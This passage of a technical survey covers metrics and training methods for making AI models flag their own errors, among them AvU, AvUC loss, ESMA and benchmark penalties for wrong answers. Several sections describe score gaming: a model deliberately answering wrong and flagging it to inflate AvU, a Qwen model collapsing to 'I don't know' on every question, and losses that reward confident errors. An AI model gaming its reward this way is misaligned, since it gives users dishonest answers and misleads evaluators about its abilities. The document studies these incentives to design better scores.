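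In *Certainly Uncertain*, Chandu, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed a score that uses graded confidence instead of flags. They built a set of 178,000 questions about images. Half are answerable, and the correct response to the rest is "I don't know". They made many of the unanswerable questions by using software to remove the relevant object from the picture. After responding, the model judges whether its response was right, and the probability it gives to "yes" is its confidence, P. A right response earns P points and a wrong one loses P, with half marks for a partly correct response. The average is the confidence-weighted accuracy.

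Chandu and colleagues wanted confidence-weighted accuracy to rise with accuracy and fall with calibration error, and it did across their models. But it does not reward honest confidence. If a response has probability p of being right and the model reports confidence P, the expected score is P × (2p − 1). This is highest at P = 1 when p is above 0.5 and at P = 0 when p is below 0.5. A model that is right 70% of the time would average 0.28 if it reported 0.70 and 0.40 if it reported 1. The Brier score favours the honest report, with an expected penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.70 and 0.30 for reporting 1. A model that maximised confidence-weighted accuracy would report only 0 and 1, and its score would then equal the ranking score at α = 1.

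### Answers that the model withholds

Many language models express doubt by declining to answer. The evaluator then has three outcomes (right, wrong and declined) instead of four, and can't separate accurate-uncertain from inaccurate-uncertain cases because a declined question has no answer to grade. The evaluator can still compute the model's accuracy when certain, but not sensitivity, specificity, precision or AvU.

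One way to separate the two cases is to ask again and insist on an answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, ran two small OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, first without special instructions and then with an instruction to make a best guess:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, free to decline | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
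| GPT-5-mini, asked to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, free to decline | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, asked to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

If GPT-5-mini's other answers stayed about the same, the four counts, as percentages of all questions, are roughly 16.0 right and given, 5.8 right but withheld, 20.8 wrong but given, and 55.9 wrong and withheld. The model withheld 73% of its errors and 27% of its correct answers, and about nine in ten withheld answers would have been wrong. Its AvU would be 0.73. Declining every question would score higher, at 0.78, because most of its answers were wrong.

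The same subtraction fails for o4-mini. Its accuracy fell slightly when it had to guess, so the subtraction gives a negative number of correct withheld answers. Language models' answers vary between runs, and with so few withheld answers this variation hides the result. A better method is to grade the model's forced answer to each question it declined. Asking for the answer and the certainty report in separate contexts, as Park and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

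Long responses need a further step, because a model may be sure of some claims and doubtful about others. In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned each doubtful claim into a short question, such as when a company was founded, and put it to the same model. They counted the doubt as justified if the model got the answer wrong, and the share of justified doubts is a version of uncertainty precision. When they asked Mistral-7B to say where it was unsure, this share was 77% in biographies but only 30% in answers to LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics. Part of the gap is expected because errors were rarer in LongFact, where 89% of the claims the model made without doubt were correct, compared with 44% in the biographies. The method may also miscount a few doubts, since a model can guess a date correctly without knowing it.

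Other evaluators avoid grading withheld answers by asking questions that have no answer, so declining is always right. *VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) pairs 300 impossible or fictional images with 1,500 questions, such as what a mechanical horse consumes to keep running. Without answer options, the model LLaVA 7B declined at least 95% of these questions. But it also declined 97% of a set of ordinary, answerable questions, so its refusals did not distinguish impossible questions from answerable ones. When given options, it declined at most 4% of the impossible questions.

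A model that declines every question would get full marks on a test with only unanswerable ones, so these tests need answerable questions too. Even then, they measure something different from the four counts. If a model declines an answerable question it would have got wrong, Saadat and colleagues count a mistake, but forcing it to answer would show that its doubt was justified.

### What benchmarks do with wrong and declined answers

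Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. A model therefore gets a higher expected score by guessing than by saying "I don't know", as long as the guess has any chance of being right. Of ten popular benchmarks that OpenAI reviewed, nine give no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a response with factual errors.

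A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L and declining earns 0, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × L. This is above zero when:

p > L / (1 + L)

To make a model answer only when it is more than t sure, the evaluator sets t = L / (1 + L) and solves for the penalty:

L = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, 75% requires 3 and 90% requires 9. OpenAI's 2025 paper prints the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3. The evaluator can get the same effect by giving no points for a wrong answer and points equal to the threshold for declining, such as 0.75 points for a threshold of 75%.

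This is the cost rule again, where withholding a right answer loses one point and giving a wrong one loses L points. With L = 1, this is called the net score, which has the same 50% cut as AvU. If the evaluator knows the withheld answers, AvU equals the net score plus the error rate over all answers. In the running example, that is 0.66 + 0.20 = 0.86. The two scores therefore reward the same flags, but if a model learns the right answer to a question and continues to flag it, its net score stays the same while its AvU falls. AvU therefore also creates an incentive for deliberate errors during training.

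A third rule divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined. This is the hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis. A model can get a perfect rate of zero by declining every question. The rate can also get worse when a model learns more. Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions right and 400 wrong, and declines 400. Its rate is 400/800, or 50%. If it then correctly answered 100 of the questions it had declined, its rate would rise to 400/700, or 57%.

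| Rule | Best strategy for a model that maximises its score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Answer everything |
| Penalty of 1 (net score) | Answer when more than 50% sure |
| Penalty of 9 | Answer when more than 90% sure |
| Low hallucination rate | Decline everything |

These rules put real models in different orders. Kalai and colleagues also tested four larger models on SimpleQA. The hallucination rates below are derived from their rounded scores:

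| Model | Accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | about 97% |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | about 86% |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | about 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | about 48% |

Gemini has the highest accuracy, but also the highest hallucination rate because it almost never declined to answer. Claude, which declined about a third of the questions, has the lowest accuracy and the lowest hallucination rate. When instructed to guess, Claude raised its accuracy to 0.46, so it was right on roughly a quarter of the questions it had declined.

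Kalai and colleagues then examined whether the scoring rule would discourage developers from reducing errors. Each model answered every question twice and declined if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This method lowered accuracy for all four models. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, while its net score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who competes on accuracy would therefore have a reason not to use the method.

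The proposed remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question. When the models were told that a wrong answer would lose as many points as a right one earned, their net scores rose even without the consistency check, from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4 and from 0.07 to 0.14 for Claude. With the rule stated, the consistency check improved every model's score at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. At a penalty of 0, the improvement came from choosing the better of two answers instead of declining.

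The models were still far from the best strategy. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. They were given the rule and mostly declined more often as the penalty rose, but they remained too confident in their answers.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that stating the scoring rule makes a test fairer but less like ordinary use, since people rarely tell a chatbot how bad a wrong answer would be. They point out that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. A model that responds well to a stated penalty may still fail to recognise from an ordinary question how harmful a mistake would be.

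The hallucination rate is also easy to misread, because it covers only the questions a model did not get right, while accuracy covers all questions. The website Live in the Future lists AA-Omniscience hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, though newer models have since replaced all three. It also lists an accuracy of 57% for GPT-5.5, so the 86% applies to the remaining 43% of questions. GPT-5.5 therefore answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and declined about 6%, which is 0.65 wrong answers for every right one. The website's figure of 1.51 is incorrect because it comes from dividing 86 by 57.

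A model with 90% accuracy could have the same 86% hallucination rate as GPT-5.5 if it answered 8.6% of the questions wrongly and declined 1.4%. About 9% of the answers it gave would be wrong, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of those it either answers wrongly or declines, so someone deciding whether to trust an answer also needs to know the model's accuracy.

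## Training models to score well

Developers can also use a joint score as a training objective. The accuracy-versus-uncertainty score (AvU) requires only the correct answers, not labels for how uncertain the model should have been. But most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which cannot use the raw counts from which AvU is calculated.

Gradient descent trains a network by reducing a loss function, which measures how badly the network is doing. The training program calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Suppose a wrong answer has an uncertainty of 0.64 and the threshold is 0.80. A tiny change in the weights might raise the uncertainty to 0.641, but the answer would still be inaccurate-certain and AvU would stay the same. AvU changes only when an answer's uncertainty crosses the threshold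 or the answer switches between right and wrong, and then it jumps. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the training program can't use it to decide which way to move the weights.

### Soft counts

Krishnan and Tickoo replaced the four counts with sums of fractions. They still use a threshold to place each answer in one of the four cells, but each answer adds a fraction to its cell's total instead of 1. The fraction depends on the confidence p and on tanh(u), where u is the predictive entropy. Tanh maps the entropy to the range from 0 to 1. An entropy of 0 stays at 0, and an entropy of 1 becomes 0.76.

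| Cell | What each answer adds |
|---|---|
| Accurate-certain | p × (1 − tanh u) |
| Accurate-uncertain | p × tanh u |
| Inaccurate-certain | (1 − p) × (1 − tanh u) |
| Inaccurate-uncertain | (1 − p) × tanh u |

Their accuracy-versus-uncertainty calibration loss, or AvUC loss, combines the four totals:

AvUC loss = log(1 + (n_AU + n_IC) / (n_AC + n_IU))

This is the negative logarithm of AvU, calculated from the soft counts. It reaches zero only when both unfavourable totals are zero.

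Take an imaginary batch of four images, with three possible classes and a threshold of 0.80:

| Image | Correct? | Class probabilities | u | tanh u | Cell | Soft count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.375 | accurate-certain | 0.562 |
| B | yes | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 1.08 | 0.793 | accurate-uncertain | 0.317 |
| C | no | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.564 | inaccurate-certain | 0.087 |
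| D | no | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.03 | 0.774 | inaccurate-uncertain | 0.387 |

The loss is log(1 + (0.317 + 0.087) / (0.562 + 0.387)), or 0.355. If the network becomes slightly more confident about A, A stays in the same cell but its soft count rises and the loss falls, so gradient descent can reduce the loss.

The threshold has to be set from the network's own uncertainties, which mean little before training. Krishnan and Tickoo therefore train with only the ordinary loss for the first few passes through the data, then set the threshold halfway between the mean uncertainties of correct and wrong predictions. From then on they add the AvUC loss to the ordinary loss, with a weight of 3 in their main experiments. They also tried a version that covers many thresholds at once, which gave similar results but took more computation.

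A variant that takes less compute rescales the trained network's outputs without changing its weights. It uses temperature scaling and picks the temperature that gives the lowest AvUC loss on held-out images.

### Tests on corrupted images

Krishnan and Tickoo tested both methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and on the smaller CIFAR-10. They trained on clean images and tested on 80 corrupted versions of each test set, made by applying 16 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. Their main network was Bayesian, meaning that it learned a range of plausible values for each weight. They averaged its predictions over 128 random draws from those ranges.

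These are their average results over the 16 kinds of damage at the greatest strength. The Brier score here adds up the squared errors for all classes, so it can exceed 1:

| Network | ImageNet ECE | ImageNet Brier | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.194 | 0.964 | 0.315 | 0.785 |
| Plain, ordinary temperature scaling | 0.160 | 0.945 | 0.199 | 0.697 |
| Ensemble | 0.088 | 0.888 | 0.161 | 0.639 |
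| Bayesian | 0.119 | 0.922 | 0.239 | 0.702 |
| Bayesian, AvUC temperature | 0.080 | 0.914 | 0.159 | 0.657 |
| Bayesian, AvUC loss | 0.054 | 0.900 | 0.137 | 0.646 |

Training with the AvUC loss cut the Bayesian network's ECE by more than half on ImageNet and by about two fifths on CIFAR-10. It also improved the Brier score, which the loss does not target directly. The ensemble had slightly better average Brier scores on both datasets, so whether the AvUC network leads depends on the measure.

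The case is weaker for plain networks. On CIFAR-10 at the greatest corruption strength, the AvUC loss lowered the plain network's ECE from 31.5% to 23.2%, and the temperature variant lowered it to 27.7%. On clean and mildly corrupted images, the temperature variant did better than the loss. Krishnan and Tickoo compare these figures only with the untreated network. Ordinary temperature scaling, which their appendix lists separately, reached 19.9% at the greatest strength, lower than both new methods.

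The temperature variant also did worse than its base model when Krishnan and Tickoo tested whether entropy could distinguish blurred CIFAR-10 images from clean ones. The area under the ROC curve was 0.859 for the Bayesian network, 0.955 after training with the AvUC loss and 0.812 with the AvUC temperature. Ordinary temperature scaling lowered it to 0.811, so the drop probably comes from the rescaling and not the AvUC target. With ten classes, a new temperature can change which images have the highest entropy. On ImageNet, the AvUC temperature raised the area slightly, from 0.964 to 0.969.

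A network can still classify a blurred image correctly, so recognising blur is different from recognising an error. The paper's curves of uncertainty sensitivity are closer to what a user needs, and they show that the AvUC network flagged more of its errors than the others at the corruptions shown. However, the paper does not plot specificity beside them, and a network that became more uncertain about everything would also flag more errors. The AvUC network also did better across thresholds on AvU, which counts false alarms, but it had been trained on that score. When corruption makes most answers wrong, extra flags raise AvU even if they fall at random.

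### An incentive for confident errors

In *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, Karandikar, Cain and colleagues (2021) found that adding the AvUC loss to non-Bayesian networks gave poorly calibrated models. They suspected that the loss encourages a network to become more confident in wrong predictions it is already certain about.

Image C in the batch shows how this happens. The network misclassifies it with a confidence of 0.80. If that confidence rises to 0.90, with the remaining probability split equally among the other classes, the soft count for C falls from 0.087 to 0.062, because the factor 1 − p shrinks faster than the factor for certainty grows. Becoming more confident in the wrong answer therefore lowers the whole loss, from 0.355 to 0.337. If the confidence drops to 0.75 instead, the soft count rises to 0.093. At 0.70 the entropy would pass the threshold and the loss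 would fall to 0.243, but gradient descent follows the local slope, which leads toward higher confidence.

Correct answers above the threshold have the opposite problem. If the network becomes more confident about B, B's soft count grows, which raises the loss. The loss therefore tends to reinforce the network's existing behaviour on these answers when it should reverse it. The ordinary loss counteracts this because it penalises confident errors heavily. A different balance between the two losses may explain why Krishnan and Tickoo saw ECE fall for a plain network while Karandikar and colleagues did not.

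Karandikar and colleagues tested their explanation by blocking the gradient that runs through the confidence terms. The networks then came out well calibrated, which is good evidence that these terms caused the trouble. Their more lasting repair, soft AvUC, removes the confidence terms and also softens the threshold. It starts from h*, the entropy divided by its maximum, and converts it into a degree of uncertainty t:

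t = logistic((1/T) × log(h*(1 − κ) / ((1 − h*)κ)))

Here κ sets the position of the threshold and T its sharpness. A wrong answer adds t × tanh(u) to the inaccurate-uncertain total and (1 − t) × (1 − tanh(u)) to the inaccurate-certain one. Correct answers split between their two cells in the same way, so an answer's weight shifts gradually from one cell to the other as its uncertainty changes.

With κ = 0.5 and T = 1, t equals h*. The loss for the four images is then 0.567. It rises to 0.719 if the network becomes 90% confident in its wrong answer about C, so training now discourages that change.

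Among the four extra losses that Karandikar and colleagues compared, soft AvUC had the largest effect on ECE across their datasets and main losses. On CIFAR-100, their soft losses cut ECE by up to 82% with a 0.7% relative drop in accuracy. These results are about calibration, not the share of errors that a network flags. *ESD* (2023), a paper on another trainable calibration measure, notes as a drawback that soft AvUC requires the developer to choose both κ and T.

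Any loss built from the four counts also runs into difficulty when a large network gets every training image right with high confidence. Both inaccurate cells are then empty, so the network has no training errors from which to learn to be less confident. Karandikar and colleagues could still improve calibration on test images in this situation, but only by changing the training procedure.

### Outlining organs in medical scans

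Clinicians need outlines of the organs on a scan before radiotherapy. Neural networks can draw these quickly, but someone then has to check them for mistakes. In *Improving Uncertainty-Error Correspondence in Deep Bayesian Medical Image Segmentation*, Mody, Chaves-de-Plaza and colleagues (2024) wanted a network to be uncertain only where its outline was wrong, so that people could use its uncertainty to find the mistakes.

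One study added an accuracy-versus-uncertainty (AvU) loss when training a Bayesian network to label each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) in a scan. The data were CT scans of the head and neck and MR scans of the prostate, including scans from outside the training distribution. The study compared this network with the same kind of network without the loss, an ensemble, five losses meant to improve calibration, and test-time augmentation, which runs a network on several altered copies of a scan. The AvU loss used the full range of possible entropy values, whereas Krishnan and Tickoo had derived a threshold from data.

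The Bayesian network trained with the loss was less uncertain about accurate voxels than the one trained without it, and about equally uncertain about inaccurate ones. Uncertainty therefore became more concentrated on errors, but only because it fell on accurate voxels. In terms of the four counts, this should mean fewer false alarms and about the same number of flagged errors. A clinician would waste less time checking correct outlines but would probably not find many errors that the old network had left unflagged.

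When evaluating the networks, Mody and colleagues counted small inaccuracies as accurate if they resembled the differences between two human experts' outlines. This is sensible for a clinician who would not correct such differences, but it makes the results hard to compare with studies that treat every mislabelled voxel as an error.

They also reject the uncertainty calibration error, a measure that Krishnan and Tickoo had used as evidence. It compares a network's error rate with its entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1, as if the two should match. The objection is right, because the two can differ even when a network is perfectly calibrated. In a two-class task, probabilities of 0.89 and 0.11 have a scaled entropy of 0.5, but a perfectly calibrated network would be wrong on only 11% of such cases, so the measure would give it an error of 0.39.

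### Evolution instead of gradients

Language models pose a further problem when the answer and the certainty report come from separate conversations, as in the tests by Park and colleagues. Because the reward depends on both replies together, they looked for a method that needs no gradient. They call it ESMA (Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment).

An evolution strategy tries out random changes to the whole model. ESMA makes 32 copies and adds a little random noise to every weight in each. Every copy handles 256 questions, both by answering them and by saying whether it knows the answer. The program standardises the copies' average rewards, so that an average copy scores zero, and updates the model:

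new weights = old weights + α × (1/N) Σ_i F_i ε_i

Here N is the number of copies, ε_i the noise added to copy i, F_i its standardised reward and α the step size. The update moves the weights towards noise that helped and away from noise that hurt. Park and colleagues repeated this 750 times, using questions from TriviaQA.

The reward is one point for a correct answer plus one point for a certainty report that matches:

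| | Says it knows | Says it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

Averaged over many questions, this is accuracy plus AvU.

### Deliberate errors

A model should not be trained on AvU alone, because reliably wrong answers are easier to produce than right ones and the model can gain by giving up answers that it knows. The imaginary model with 860 matching reports out of 1,000 would earn 860 points. Another model could give an obviously wrong answer to every question and say each time that it does not know. It would earn the full 1,000 points because all of its reports would be true.

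Park and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5 1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Under the same settings as ESMA, the model learned to reply "I don't know" to every direct question, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. They then reduced the step size and trained it again:

| Reward | Accuracy | AvU | d'type2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.9% | 53.3% | 0.20 |
| Correct answers only | 44.2% | 54.7% | 0.24 |
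| Agreement only, smaller steps | 35.7% | 67.1% | 0.65 |
| Both (ESMA) | 41.9% | 68.9% | 0.93 |

In the collapse, the model refused to answer rather than inventing falsehoods, and this is not evidence that it intended to deceive. The training favoured whatever raised the score. With smaller steps, the model got better at recognising its errors but still lost about a sixth of its correct answers.

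The combined reward removes the gain from deliberate errors. An answer with probability p of being right receives 2p on average if the model claims to know it, and 1 if the model says it does not. Claiming to know gives a higher expected reward only when p is above one half, the same threshold as for AvU. A model that knows the answer loses a point if it deliberately answers wrong and says it does not know.

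However, the reward gives the model no incentive to answer correctly when it says it does not know, because right and wrong answers then both earn 1. A model with a 40% chance of being right could stop trying without losing any reward. Making a correct answer worth slightly more than a matching report would fix this without moving the 50% cutoff. Accuracy for Qwen2.5 1.5B fell only slightly, from 42.9% to 41.9%, which suggests that the problem was minor in practice.

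### What ESMA changed

ESMA raised both AvU and d'type2 in every model that Park and colleagues trained:

| Model | d'type2 before | d'type2 after | AvU before | AvU after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 62.7% | 69.6% | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 61.7% | 69.9% | 50.4% | 60.7% |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 52.8% | 67.9% | 46.5% | 55.6% |
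| Llama3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 49.6% | 67.7% | 53.7% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 57.0% | 78.0% | 69.0% | 76.2% |

The jump in accuracy for Qwen2.5 3B is odd. Before training it did worse than the 1.5B version, so some of its errors may have come from failing to give answers in the required form, not from missing facts. ESMA trained it on other TriviaQA questions, which is unlikely to have taught it the facts behind another 15% of the test.

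The published ratios for Qwen2.5 3B also reveal its four counts, here per 1,000 questions:

| | n_ac | n_au | n_ic | n_iu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 83 | 274 | 99 | 544 |
| After | 361 | 151 | 153 | 335 |

Before training, the model flagged 82% of its answers as unknown, including most of its correct ones. Training cut the share of correct answers it flagged from 77% to 29%, but also cut the share of errors it flagged from 85% to 69%, and the number of unflagged errors rose by half. If a missed error is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, the flagging is worse for the user after training than before. However, the user also gets many more correct answers, and could probably recover the missed flags with a stricter threshold. The model's AUROC2, calculated from the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no", rose from 0.60 to 0.75.

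Park and colleagues' own results suggest that ordinary gradient training can, to some extent, optimise a reward that spans separate contexts, although they argue that it cannot. When they trained Qwen2.5 3B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares the rewards of several replies to the same prompt, d'type2 rose to 0.87 and AvU to 70.5%, slightly above ESMA's AvU. But GRPO left accuracy at 35.0%, so flagging every answer would have given an AvU of 65.0%. ESMA's model beat the better of flagging every answer or flagging none by 18 points, compared with 5 for GRPO's. In the 1.5B model, GRPO also took more than four times as much computing as ESMA.

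### New facts, other languages and other prompts

Park and colleagues tested whether a model recognises what it knows or has only learned that certain topics are familiar. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B facts about invented events, then trained it with ESMA on TriviaQA. Its d'type2 on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which they take as evidence that the model draws on its own knowledge.

The other figures in that test make the result much less convincing. Accuracy was 51.1% and AvU was 49.0%, almost the same as the 48.9% the model would get by flagging every answer. If all these figures describe the same replies, the model claimed to know only about one answer in a thousand, down from roughly half before ESMA. Its d'type2 would then depend on a handful of replies, and its flags would not help someone asking about the invented events.

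The same model's d'type2 rose in other languages, from 0.08 to 0.29 in Chinese, from 0.27 to 0.42 in Korean and from 0.49 to 0.63 in Spanish. AvU rose only in Spanish. In Chinese, where the model got about 94% of the questions wrong, the figures imply that it flagged about 7% of its errors before ESMA and 3% after. The training may have improved how well the model's confidence separates right from wrong answers in these languages, but the model's cut-off between yes and no was badly placed for questions this hard.

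The two metrics also moved in opposite directions on other English question sets. On NQ Open, d'type2 for Qwen2.5 3B rose from 0.34 to 0.84 while AvU fell from 82.8% to 62.4%. The model had become more likely to say yes, and its answers there were still wrong more than three quarters of the time.

The change of prompt gives better support. Park and colleagues put the questions in a single prompt that let the model reply "I don't know", a format not used during ESMA. They then counted how often three things agreed: whether the model's original answer was right, whether it had claimed to know the answer, and whether it now gave one. For Qwen2.5 3B, all three agreed on 28.9% of questions before ESMA and 59.7% after. A model that had only learned to say yes or no to one wording would probably not improve this much.

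### Whether a trained score still works as a test

A developer who trains a model on AvU can still measure AvU on new questions, and the four counts will still show how many errors a user would miss. But a higher AvU is no longer good evidence that the model recognises its errors better, because training may have raised it in some other way.

Park and colleagues give the example of R-Tuning, a method that teaches a model to answer questions within its knowledge and decline the rest. It raised AvU for a version of Qwen2.5 1.5B from 60.4% to 78.5%, while accuracy fell from 43.0% to 21.2% and d'type2 fell from 0.44 to −0.24. At that final accuracy, flagging every answer would give an AvU of 78.8%, so even after an 18-point gain the model did no better than that. Anyone who followed only AvU would have seen a large improvement, although R-Tuning did not use AvU as its reward and did well on the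 measure its designers had chosen.

Training is less likely to accidentally inflate a score it did not use. When Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B to state calibrated confidence, its ECE fell from 73.3% to 2.1%, but its AUROC2 rose only from 0.60 to 0.64. After ESMA, the rise in AUROC2 is stronger evidence of improvement than the rise in AvU, because AvU was half of the reward. AUROC2 is not fully independent of AvU, though, since both come from the same yes-or-no question.

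Another safeguard is to keep training from changing the model's answers. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) first generated a language model's answers and held them fixed. They then used a small set of added weights to train only the probability of error that the model states after answering. The model therefore can't increase its reward by answering badly.

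They compared two rewards for Qwen2.5 7B. One used the Brier score. The other used a target based on how much several sampled answers differed in meaning, converted into a probability of error. Training used factual questions, and the final test used mathematics problems:

| Model | ECE, facts | AUROC2, facts | ECE, mathematics | AUROC2, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.420 | 0.519 | 0.322 | 0.538 |
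| Untrained, reasons first | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
| Brier reward | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Sampling-based reward | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

The Brier reward greatly improved both measures on factual questions. On mathematics, it still helped the model rank its answers, but the model's ECE was slightly worse than before any training, which tests on factual questions alone would not have shown.

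The sampling-based reward did far better on ECE in both tests. Its weakness is that the target depends on how consistently the model answers, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is trained to be confident in that answer. This may be why the Brier reward, which uses the correct answers directly, had a slightly higher AUROC2 on factual questions.
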